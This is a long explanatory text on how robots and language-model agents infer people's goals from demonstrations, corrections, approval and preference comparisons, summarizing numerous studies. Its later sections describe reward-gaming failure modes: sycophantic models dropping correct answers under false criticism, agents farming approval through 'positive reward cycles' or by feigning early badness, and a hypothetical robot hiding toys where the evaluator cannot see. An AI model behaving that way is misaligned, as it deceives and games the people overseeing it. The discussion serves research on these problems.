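Alternatively, the video can specify only the method. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a language-model agent the goal as a written instruction and let it look up clips from a demonstration when it needs to see, for example, how to hold an object. This raised its success rate on a simulated benchmark from 92.6% to 96.5%. When the instruction differs from what the demonstrator did, the agent's prompt specifies which parts of the demonstration no longer apply. This works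 well when a person can state the goal, but it doesn't test whether a robot can infer the goal from a demonstration.

Entangle's behaviour in unusual cases shows how one system can appear to copy movements in one test and goals in another. Xiang and colleagues showed it a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and placing it in a holder, then ran the robot at an empty table. The robot closed its right gripper on nothing, brought the grippers together, and opened the right one, then the left. The researchers rightly take this as evidence that the system follows the video, but a person who had understood the goal would have stopped or looked for the pen.

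In another test, the video showed a brush sweeping a plastic block into a dustpan. The robot had a banana, a wooden block and a cardboard box, and it used the banana to sweep the block into the box. This looks like L3, but the robot could have succeeded by applying the same movement to the objects in the corresponding places, since sweeping with a banana takes nearly the same movement as sweeping with a brush. The paper gives no success rate for such substitutions.

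A third case suggests that copying a person's motion can conflict with achieving their goal. The video showed a person lifting a cloth, moving it in a circle and tossing it. Entangle trained with a penalty for ignoring the video copied the circular wrist movement more closely but failed to toss the cloth. Without the penalty, it copied the movement only partly but tossed the cloth. Each version made only one attempt, so the difference may be luck, but the penalty encourages closeness to the recorded path, not getting the cloth where the person wanted it.

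These tests suggest that, with a suitable prompt, current systems can often work out which object to handle and where to take it, even after the objects have moved. The evidence that they infer the reason for a movement is much weaker, and the best of it comes from Rational Inverse Reasoning, whose designers built the search for reasons into the system by hand.

Psychologists separate motion from intent more cleanly by showing a demonstration that fails. In a 1995 study that Zhou and colleagues cite as an inspiration, Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-old children watch an adult try and fail to do something, such as pull a toy apart. Many of the children then did what the adult had been trying to do. A robot would repeat the failure if it copied movements, but not if it had inferred the goal. None of the robot studies described here reports such a test, although it would need only a few videos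 of people dropping the tea bag beside the cup.

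## Corrections in words

If a robot makes matcha after watching someone steep a tea bag, the person can resolve the ambiguity in the demonstration by saying, "No, I wanted black tea." Someone giving a correction has just seen what the agent misunderstood, whereas someone giving a demonstration has to guess what it might misunderstand. The person correcting the agent also doesn't need to be able to do the task. However, the agent has to make the mistake first, which matters much more when it is giving medicine than when it is making tea.

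A correction means little without the attempt it refers to. Suppose a person wants a vase in one of 32 places along a shelf, all equally likely. The robot puts it in the middle, and the person says, "Further left." That rules out about half the shelf. If the robot always tries the middle of what remains, five such corrections leave a single place. A robot that heard the same five remarks but kept no record of where it had put the vase would have learned almost nothing. If the person said only "wrong" each time, each remark would rule out just the place where the vase stood, leaving 27 places after five attempts.

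In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a remark depends on both the goal and the attempt. "Further left" is likely if the person wants the vase to the left of where it is, and unlikely otherwise. The likelihood also depends on what else the person could have said, as in Jeon and colleagues' account. Someone who wanted the vase at the far end would probably have said "much further".

The agent also has to work out which part of the attempt the remark is about. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked two leading commercial language models to be concise after each had written a long explanation. One wrote a shorter explanation, while the other promised to keep its answers short from then on but left the explanation as it was.

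### Scripted corrections in two simulated worlds

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained agents to use corrections on unfamiliar tasks. The experiments used two simulated worlds, and a script wrote all the corrections.

The first world is a building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can't see through walls or closed doors. It receives an instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square", which takes five steps to carry out. After each attempt, the script finds the first step the agent failed to complete and turns it into a correction, such as "Enter the blue room."

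In the second world, a robot gripper has to push one of three blocks to a target among five immovable blocks. The instruction names the block to push and an immovable block near the target, so it doesn't specify the exact target. The corrections give a direction ("Move a little left"), refer to another block ("Move closer to the pink block") or name the block to push.

The agent's network has three modules. The instruction module converts the instruction into a list of numbers. The correction module does the same for each earlier attempt paired with the correction that followed it, then averages the results. The policy module combines both outputs with what the agent currently sees and chooses an action.

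Training works as follows:

1. For each training task, the researchers train an expert by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the task's true reward.
2. The agent attempts the task with only the instruction.
3. The expert labels every situation that the agent got into with the action it would have taken there.
4. The script writes a correction, the agent tries again, and the expert labels the new attempt. This continues for up to five corrections.
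5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the agent's choices match the expert's labels, and the improved agent goes through the whole cycle again.

Because the expert labels the agent's own attempts, the agent learns to recover from the mistakes it makes. The expert and the true reward are needed only in training. After that, the agent gets only instructions and corrections, and its weights stay fixed. Training took 51,000 corrections for the rooms and 33,750 for the blocks, so it would have been hard to do with human teachers.

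The table shows average scores on new tasks. In the rooms, the score is the share of the five steps the agent completed. For the blocks, it is the share of the distance to the target the agent covered.

| What the agent received | Rooms | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7% | 65% |
| Instruction and 1 correction | 46% | 80% |
| Instruction and 2 corrections | 65% | 84% |
| Instruction and 3 corrections | 73% | 85% |
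| Instruction and 5 corrections | 82% | 90% |
| Full information from the start, no corrections | 73% | 96% |

"Full information" means all five steps in the rooms and the exact target coordinates for the blocks. In the rooms, the agent did better with four or five corrections than a separate agent that received all five steps at once, probably because each correction came when the agent needed it. With ten corrections, twice as many as in training, the scores rose to 86% and 95%. An agent that learned each new task by reinforcement learning eventually did better, but needed more than 1,000 attempts to reach a similar level.

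Co-Reyes and colleagues also removed parts of the agent's input, but only in the rooms. Without the record of its earlier attempts, the agent scored 77% after five corrections, compared with 82% for the full agent. This small difference seems to contradict the claim that a correction needs its attempt, but it is probably small because "Enter the blue room" makes sense whatever the agent did before. Removing the record should lower the score more with the blocks, where a correction like "Move a little left" depends on the previous attempt, but the researchers didn't run that test. An agent that received only the latest correction scored 63%, because it tended to forget its earlier progress and undo it.

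Vague corrections helped much less. When the script gave only the direction of the next room, the agent scored 56% after five corrections. With yes/no remarks such as "you are in the wrong room", it scored 9%, barely above the 7% it got from the instruction alone. As with the vase on the shelf, being told only "wrong" leaves most of the possibilities open.

Some failures came from following the latest correction too literally. In one episode, the agent had learned from corrections to fetch a green ball from the purple room. The next correction was to go to the green goal, and the agent went there without the ball. In another, the agent had nearly pushed a block to its target when it received two corrections to go near the green block. It changed its route, and the green block then stood in its way.

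### Robots that learn from people's remarks

People phrase corrections differently from a script. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had 35 people without technical training teach simulated robots by typing messages. A program gave each person a task, such as making a robot dog hop. The person had up to seven rounds to teach it to the robot and decided whether the robot had succeeded.

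Google's language model PaLM 2 turned each message into a short program that defines a reward, for example for bringing the robot's hand close to an apple. A motion planner then found movements that earn that reward. Because the model's interpretation of the goal is written as code, an engineer can check it. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning similarly expresses the goal as a reward function.

Liang and colleagues collected conversations with the unmodified model, then used the 299 successful ones, along with reworded copies, to train two improved versions. LMPC-Skip learned to go straight to the program that finally worked. LMPC-Rollouts learned to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the person would say next. Before each reply, it generates eight possible continuations, picks the shortest one that ends in success, and sends the first program in it.

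The table shows the results on 27 tasks not used in training. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of sessions in which the robot failed at first but succeeded after corrections.

| Model | Success overall | Success on the first message | Success after corrections | First failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, unmodified | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 27% |
| PaLM 2 with similar past conversations in its prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 33% |
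| LMPC-Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 31% |
| LMPC-Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 48% |

LMPC-Rollouts gained 17 points from understanding the first message and 10 points from corrections. It was also much better at repairing a first failure, while LMPC-Skip was not. Learning from whole conversations therefore seems to teach a model to use corrections, while learning only from the final program mostly teaches it to guess better. The average number of messages in successful sessions fell from 2.4 to 1.9.

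After training on conversations about three kinds of robot, LMPC-Rollouts had a success rate 31.5 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's on two new kinds, which use different commands. In a small test of eight tasks on real robots, the success rate rose from 54% to 75%. Even so, people rated only 26.5% of LMPC-Rollouts' replies to their follow-up messages as correct, up from 18.1% for the unmodified model.

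Liang and colleagues also labelled the training conversations of the ten most successful users. They then added this label to every conversation at test time, so that the model responded to everyone as if they were a good teacher. In the part of the experiment that tested this, removing the label lowered the success of LMPC-Rollouts on new tasks by 10.5 points. In terms of the formula with β, the label makes the model treat people's words as more reliable than they are. This helped on average, but it could reduce success with someone who often misspeaks.

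### Language models with a teacher who has the answer

Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026, with several authors in common, describe ways to train language models to use feedback without human teachers. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini et al., 2026) takes the term "social meta-learning" from developmental psychology, where it describes how children learn to learn from others. Klissarov and colleagues call their method RL²F, for reinforcement learning with language feedback, after RL².

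In both methods, one language model plays the student and another plays the teacher. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, because its advantage is information: it can see the correct solution, or the results of testing the student's program. Training proceeds in five steps:

1. The program picks a problem with an answer that software can check.
2. The student tries to solve it.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher explains what went wrong without giving away the solution.
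4. The student tries again, up to a maximum number of turns.
5. The conversation earns a reward if the student reaches the correct answer, and otherwise earns nothing.

Cook's group run eight conversations about each problem, and the training algorithm makes the student's replies in the more successful ones more likely. On problems too hard to solve right away, conversations in which the student uses the teacher's hints succeed more often, so the student learns to use feedback without being scored on how well it does so. A later success receives a smaller reward than an early one, which also encourages the student to need few hints.

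Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition math problems in conversations of up to four turns. They compared it with the same model trained by reinforcement learning to answer in one turn. The two models' first answers were about equally good, but the model trained on conversations gained a larger lead with each hint, up to ten turns. Giving the single-turn model four times as many practice answers per problem didn't eliminate the difference. A stronger teacher helped the student model at test time but made little difference in training.

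The skill carried over between subjects. A student trained on mathematics made better use of feedback on programming problems, and vice versa.

RL²F applies the same idea to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons at length before it answers. Klissarov and colleagues trained it on a private set of mathematics problems harder than those Cook's group used. On HardMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems, the model's accuracy after several rounds of feedback nearly matched that of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. An automatic check suggested that the teacher gave away the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

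The team then tested the model on other kinds of task without further training. A teacher gave feedback in the first three tasks in the table. In the others, the model interacted directly with a game, a puzzle or a simulated conversation, without a teacher. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Before training | Single-turn training | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
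| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Grouping words (Only Connect Wall) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Decoding a circuit | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Eliciting a user's preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Recommending films | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
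| Editing code | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

With a teacher, the trained model scored about 7 points higher on average than the untrained model, though two thirds of that gain came from the linguistic puzzles. On the ten tasks without a teacher, the average gain was just under 5 points, with gains of 2 to 4 points each on poker, Wordle and Twenty Questions. Scores fell slightly on two tasks, word chaining and editing code.

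Klissarov and colleagues believe that the training makes the model more likely to revise its answers. In one conversation they published, the untrained model receives precise corrections to a mathematical argument, repeats its wrong answer twice, and eventually stops reasoning. The trained model revises its approach after each hint and reaches the solution. The published conversations are selected examples, but the comparison with single-turn training supports the explanation.

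### Corrections that change the weights

All these methods depend on the model using a correction while it is in the conversation, which models don't always do. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes tests in which six small models each wrote a command that failed and then received an error message. All six became much more likely to write exactly the same command again, mainly because it was now in their input, where it was easy to copy. The error message itself had little effect, though with faulty programs it made the models slightly less likely to repeat the mistake.

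*vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by turning feedback into changes to the agent's weights. After a failed attempt, the same model or a stronger one writes down what went wrong and what to do in similar cases. A hypernetwork converts this text into an adapter, a small set of changes to the agent's weights. The agent then tries again without seeing the text.

The researchers train the hypernetwork on successful attempts by an agent that had the feedback in its context. They remove the feedback from the agent's input, give it only to the hypernetwork, and train the hypernetwork until the agent takes the same actions using the adapter that the hypernetwork generates. This is also meta-training, but it produces a network that learns to adjust another.

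Wen and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on a simulated shopping site, with up to ten attempts per task. The results below are success rates. In both feedback methods, the agent also acted as its own supervisor.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback stays in the context (Reflexion, an earlier method) | 78.8% | 30.8% |
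| Feedback becomes weight changes (vSFT) | 92.7% | 49.0% |
| vSFT, first attempt only | 64.7% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.0% | 44.2% |

Further attempts with feedback raised vSFT's success rate by 28 points on the household tasks and doubled it on shopping. Another reinforcement learning method, GiGPO, reached 50.0% on shopping, about the same as vSFT. With supervisors from four model families, success on shopping ranged from 49% to 56%, and the most capable supervisors didn't always produce the best results.

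Each new adapter replaces the last and leaves the original weights unchanged, so someone can withdraw a correction by deleting its text. The researchers also merged the adapters from many tasks into one, which improved the agent's first attempts at other tasks. Merging makes sense for practical knowledge, such as how to search the shop, but would be riskier for corrections about what a particular person wants, because one customer's dislike of wool could affect another customer's order.

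### Whether the corrections are about the goal

A correction carries information about the goal if an agent that could see its whole environment and never made an error of reasoning would still need it. Such an agent wouldn't need corrections in mathematics, because the problem statement fixes the answer and the teacher's remarks help the student find its mistake. The same is true of programs that have to pass given tests, and of vSFT's household tasks, where the instruction states the goal in full.

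RL²F provides direct evidence for this reading. In a further experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student to predict the teacher's remarks as well as its own answers. The student could then criticize its own attempts without access to the solution, and it did better this way than with hints from the teacher, who had the solution. This means the student hadn't been learning what the teacher wants.

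Even in the room task of Co-Reyes and colleagues, the instruction names the object and its destination, and the corrections mostly tell the agent where these are. An agent that could see into every room wouldn't need them. In the block task, however, only the script has access to the target. There, corrections raised the score from 65% to 90%, and an agent given the exact coordinates scored 96%, which suggests that the missing information was the main obstacle. This is the clearest case of goal inference in these experiments, although the goal is only a point on a table.

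When people teach robots in words, the first message usually names the task, but people may differ on details such as how high a hop should be. Liang and colleagues note that "move a bit to the left" can mean different distances to different users, and that a good learner would adapt to each person. Their experiments measured success across all users, so they don't show how well the model adapted to individuals.

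Cook and colleagues also tested their students on problems that a simulated "lazy user" revealed one piece at a time, with a new piece in each turn. The untrained model solved 92.0% of the mathematics problems when it saw the whole question at once, and 62.7% when the question arrived in pieces. Training on conversations raised these figures to 94.1% and 69.9%, while single-turn training left the score on questions in pieces almost unchanged at 63.7%. The student learned to wait and combine information, which an agent must do if a person explains their goal bit by bit. But the simulated user supplied the next piece whatever the student said, so the student didn't have to infer what was missing.

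On other tasks, RL²F improved scores by 19 points for grouping words, but by only 3.2 for eliciting preferences and 0.3 for recommending films, the two tasks that depend most on finding out what someone wants. The model seems to have carried over mainly a readiness to revise its answers when given new information. Goal inference requires that, but it also requires knowing how people's remarks relate to their wishes, which mathematics problems don't teach.

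The same training method could test goal inference if the teacher's private information were a preference. For instance, the teacher might want a proof that a schoolchild could follow, or a program that a colleague can easily change, and would criticize correct answers that don't fit. To succeed, the student would have to work out what the teacher wanted. But software can't check such preferences as easily as it checks a number. Cook and colleagues say that extending their method to subjective tasks will require more nuanced ways of computing the reward, and they leave goals that change during a conversation to future work.

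### When the correction is wrong

The corrections in these training programs were almost always reliable, because the script had access to the next step and the teacher had access to the solution. In RL²F, the teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so any comment means that the last answer was wrong. A student that learned this perfectly would abandon its answer after every criticism, however confident it had been.

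How much an agent should defer to a critic depends on how often the critic is wrong. If an agent is 90% sure of an answer, and a critic who judges answers correctly nine times out of ten says it is wrong, the agent should now think the answer equally likely to be right or wrong, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. It should check its work before changing the answer. If the critic never errs, the agent should drop the answer at once. Training only with perfect teachers prepares an agent for critics that never err, as training with a perfect demonstrator did for DeepMind's agent.

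The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on an input, a criticism of the model's first answer and an improved answer may learn to follow criticism even when it is incorrect.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested language models by telling them that their answers to questions about chemical reactions were wrong, whether or not they were. Three versions of a model abandoned between 22% and 32% of their correct answers but corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At these rates, telling a model that all its answers are wrong improves its score only if less than about a fifth of them were already right. Accuracy fell most in the version trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers.

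These models treated "wrong" as an instruction to change the answer. They weren't trained with a teacher, as models are in social meta-learning and RL²F, so the result doesn't show how models trained that way would respond to a mistaken teacher. Neither February paper reports a test of this, and Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training method might encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the truth. In one of their published conversations, the trained model doubts a correction, checks it using a different approach, and concludes that the teacher was right. This is desirable behaviour, but a single example with a correct teacher can't show what the model would do with a mistaken one.

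Whether the agent should defer also depends on what the correction is about. If a person says, "That's not the mug I meant," the agent should almost always accept it, because the person knows best what they meant. If they say, "That mug isn't clean," the agent can check by looking at the mug. Training on mathematics with a teacher who is always right rewards the agent for deferring on questions of fact, where a real user may well be mistaken. An agent trained this way might accept a user's wrong claim about a chemical reaction as readily as their choice of mug.

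Corrections can also conflict, and the right response depends on why. If the goal stays the same and each correction is slightly unreliable, the agent should weigh them all together, regardless of order. The averaging in Co-Reyes and colleagues' correction module suits this case. If the person has changed their mind, the latest correction should count most, but an average doesn't record which one came last. The corrections in those experiments came from a script whose goal never changed, so the agent had no reason to learn to tell the two cases apart.

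## Approval, ratings and preferences as signals of the goal

A person can often tell that a robot's attempt is wrong without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Evaluative feedback, such as a nod, a star rating or a choice between two attempts, requires only that judgment. According to *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the person only has to watch the agent, judge how well it is doing and send a signal that a program can turn into a number. Unlike a demonstrator, they don't need to be able to do the task, and unlike someone giving a correction, they don't need to know why the attempt failed. The agent then has to work out what to do instead.

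Evaluative feedback also differs from an environment's reward. A game's reward follows a fixed rule and may arrive long after the moves that earned it, so the learning algorithm has to work out which moves those were. A person can consider a move's later consequences and judge it almost at once. But people don't necessarily follow a fixed rule, and if they do, the agent doesn't know what the rule is.

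### What a yes or no can carry

Suppose a person wants their room at one of 16 whole-degree temperatures, from 15 to 30, all equally likely. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely options. Three answers can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 temperatures, so the agent needs at least four to be sure of finding the right one.

Four answers are enough to identify the goal temperature only if each one halves the remaining options, which comparisons can do. If the person always prefers the temperature closer to their goal, and prefers 15 degrees to 30, the goal is 22 or lower, which leaves eight of the 16 options. If the person instead says only "right" or "wrong" about one temperature at a time, the agent needs about 8.4 answers on average and 15 in the worst case.

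The agent needs even more answers if the person makes mistakes. When one answer in ten is wrong, even the best possible question gives only about 0.53 bits of information, so the agent needs at least eight answers to be nearly certain of the goal.

The agent also has to know what the answer means. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, the agent heats it to 22, and the person says "no". If "no" means "wrong", it rules out only 22. Eight of the 15 remaining temperatures are warmer than 22, so the agent has some reason to keep heating. If "no" means "worse than last time", the goal is closer to 20 than to 22. The goal then lies between 15 and 20, so the agent should cool the room.

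"Yes" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who wants 28 degrees may approve of a change from 20 to 22 because it is an improvement. An agent that takes "yes" to mean the temperature is now what the person wants would stop six degrees short.

### People judge against what they expect

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same behaviour earns less praise later, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The participants rated each step from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

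The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked through the green cells, an alright dog that took a detour, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step. The table shows their ratings.

| What the dog had done before | Average rating | Median rating |
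|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it improved on the dog's past behaviour and punish it otherwise. Ratings varied a lot between participants, and only the bad dog's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two. The researchers had told participants beforehand how good their dog was, so the experiment shows how people's beliefs about an agent affect their feedback. That effect may be weaker when people have to form those beliefs themselves.

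MacGlashan and colleagues propose modelling such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose each of the dog's routes is a single choice, worth 0 through the green cells, 2 for the detour and 3 for the shortest route. The detour then has an advantage of +2 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −1 for the good dog.

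This matches the ratings for the bad and good dogs, but not for the alright dog. A dog that repeats its usual detour should get a neutral rating, but people gave it the lowest average rating of the three. They may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing its route with the ideal one once it was no longer making obvious mistakes. Neither a fixed standard nor a pure comparison with past behaviour fits all three groups.

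### Reading feedback by a fixed rule

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learns to predict how much approval the trainer will give each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. TAMER learns nothing from moments when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may already be satisfied. It can learn quickly. In an early Tetris test (Knox and Stone, 2008, *TAMER*), an agent trained by people cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game.

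TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same approval whenever the agent takes it. MacGlashan's group showed how this can go wrong on a small wheeled robot that was meant to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still with a rapid burst of rewards, which TAMER added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one small reward, it drove forward.

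The trainer meant the small reward as "yes, keep doing that", but it lowered TAMER's estimate of approval for staying. For example, if the predicted approval was 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a single +1 would pull the estimate for staying down towards 1, until driving had the higher estimate.

The group's alternative, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged, so even a small reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay. Because people take a moment to react, COACH applies each signal to what the robot did about 0.2 seconds earlier. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER, which failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. The comparison favours COACH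 somewhat, because the trainer was one of its designers and used feedback strategies that suit it.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH's own rule can also behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

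TAMER and COACH change the agent's weights as it learns, and they interpret feedback using rules their designers chose. A meta-trained agent would instead learn its rule from the evaluators used in training. If a scripted evaluator says "yes" only at exactly the right temperature, the agent will learn to stop at the first "yes", so it will stop too early with people who praise improvement.

The designers could vary the evaluator's rule as well as the goal, so that the agent has to infer both. With two possible rules, the 16 temperatures become 32 combinations, and the minimum number of answers rises from four to five. An older method, SABL, did part of this by estimating how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. With that estimate, the agent can learn from silence, which probably means approval if the trainer criticizes every mistake.

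### Meta-training on comparisons

Asking a person to choose between two attempts avoids part of this problem, because the person can see both and doesn't have to compare either with a remembered standard. Researchers usually model such choices by applying the formula with β from Bayesian goal inference to the two options. However, earlier methods needed up to 50,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm a single task.

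Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of comparisons needed by first training a reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks. As in MandRIL, the aim of this training is to find good starting weights. The robot practises a new task using the adapted reward model, people compare clips of its attempts, and the method adapts the model again from its starting weights using all the answers so far. In tests where a program answered the comparisons using the true reward, the robot solved almost all of six new tasks nearly every time, with a twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used.

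A good question has to be one that the person can answer, and real people found the program's questions harder. The program chose comparisons on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, since those answers should be the most informative, but the clips often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip questions and added more randomly chosen ones, but users still made mistakes. With the thermostat, choosing between 22 and 23 degrees splits the range in the same place as choosing between 15 and 30, but few people would notice a difference of one degree.

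Hejna and Sadigh's method still changes weights at test time. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained transformers that adapt to a new task with their weights fixed. The transformer receives a record of preferences from the new task, and then chooses actions that should satisfy them. The researchers tried two kinds of record:

- With step-by-step preferences, the record lists the situations in an attempt, two possible actions in each, and which one the evaluator preferred.
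- With whole-attempt preferences, the record contains two complete attempts and a single judgement of which was better.

In one test, an agent had to find an unknown location in a dark room, and in another, a simulated robot hand had to reach an unknown point. The agents received at most three recorded attempts per new task. In the dark room, agents given step-by-step preferences from good attempts matched a baseline trained with rewards and the best actions. On the reaching task, one version trained only on preferences beat that baseline. Preferences between whole attempts worked less well, as expected, since each pair provides only one bit of information. Even so, the agents did much better on the reaching task than a standard algorithm trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes.

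If an attempt in these records heads straight for the hidden location, an agent could find the goal by imitating it and ignoring the preferences. Shuffling the preference labels at test time would show how much the agent relies on them. The labels came from a program that judged actions by their true value for the task, not by whether they improved on earlier behaviour, so the results don't show how the agents would interpret the kind of feedback that people gave the virtual dog.

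### From synthetic users to real ones

People prefer different answers from a language model, so each person can serve as a separate training task. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, this way in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization). The model's input contains up to eight of one user's earlier choices and a new question. Training raises the probability of whichever of two answers that user would prefer and lowers the probability of the other.

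Large sets of real users' preferences are hard to collect, so the team generated more than a million with other language models. For general questions, it created 1,500 user descriptions and had a model choose between pairs of answers as each user would. When a description was too vague to determine a choice, as many were, the model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to justify the pick. This made later choices more consistent and gave users combinations of tastes that a stereotype would not predict.

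The table shows how often an automatic judge, given the user's description, preferred each system's answer to the original model's. Both the users and the questions were new.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% |
| Original model with the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2% |
| Model trained on all users' preferences pooled together | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
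| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Pooled training, which uses no information about the individual, raised the win rate by 22 points, so most of FSPO's gain over the original model could come from learning what the synthetic users like in general. In a separate test, FSPO scored 72.1% with four of the user's choices, the same as pooled training, and scored higher only with eight. Eight choices can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 users, too few to identify one of 1,500, though a model can give a useful answer without knowing everything about the user.

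In one published example, the user was a travel blogger who wanted long-term financial security. The model's description of her captured her taste for new experiences but emphasized nature and community and left out her concern about money. Because the description is written down, a real user could read and correct it.

Fifty people then tested the system, each choosing between pairs of answers to nine questions and then judging answers to 11 new ones. They preferred FSPO's answer over the original model's 68.2% of the time, and over one from a model trained on the synthetic data without personalization 72.3% of the time. This is good evidence that training on synthetic users helps with real ones. But the study did not include the model trained on pooled preferences, the strongest unpersonalized system in the synthetic test, so FSPO may have won by giving answers that most people like.

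Singh and colleagues have better evidence of personalization from PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences. FSPO correctly predicted new users' choices 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. A direct test would show each participant some answers personalized for somebody else. If people liked those as much as answers personalized for them, the system would have learned nothing useful about them individually.

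### Earning approval without finding the goal

An agent can also learn to get approval in ways that don't serve the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated human feedback as a reward fell into "positive reward cycles". Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards a door and no feedback for steps away from it. An agent ten steps from the door earns 10 points by walking there. If it walks back and forth instead, it earns 50 points in 100 steps without reaching the door.

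An agent can also exploit feedback that depends on its past behaviour. The same step earned the virtual dog an average of +9.8 from people who thought the dog was bad and −10.8 from people who thought it was good. An agent that maximizes praise over a long period could therefore gain by doing badly at first and then improving slowly. TAMER is partly protected because it maximizes only the approval for its next action, but it will still choose whatever looks best to the trainer at that moment.

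An agent gains nothing from approval itself if its training reward depends only on the hidden goal and it receives approval only as information. FSPO trains on the judgements themselves, so the agent does best by predicting the evaluator's judgements, including the mistaken ones. For a question like "What should I do this weekend?", the answer people prefer is probably close to what they want. For a question about how to prepare for an exam, a student may prefer an easy plan to one that would help them pass. Singh's participants chose the answers they liked best, and nobody checked whether the advice worked.

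As with other proxies, a test is informative only if approval and the goal differ and the agent has enough information to know the goal. In Dong's experiments, approval and the goal never differ, because the same reward generated the preferences and scored the agent.

A simple test would use a robot that learns from approval to put toys in a red box. While the person can see the whole room, they approve of toys in the box and disapprove of toys behind the sofa. Then the experimenters block the person's view of the space behind the sofa, which is closer to the robot than the box is. Both choices now leave a room that looks tidy and earn the same approval. A robot that has identified the goal will still carry the toys to the box, while one that has learned to make the room look tidy will put them behind the sofa.

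Removing the evaluator would be a weaker test because continuing alone doesn't show that an agent has identified the goal. TAMER's agent, for example, can continue without its trainer by using its predictions of approval.

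## Helping and asking while the goal is still uncertain

Demonstrations, corrections and approval often fit several possible goals. The agent has to act while it is unsure which one is right, and the best action depends on how sure it is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much time or effort it would take to find out more.

### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a quantity θ (theta), which represents what the person wants. Both players know the prior from which θ is drawn, but only the person sees its value. The two then act, watch each other and collect their shared reward until the game ends.

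The robot's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, but it has to learn what that reward depends on. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can act optimally if it knows the current state of the world and updates its belief about θ with Bayes' rule.

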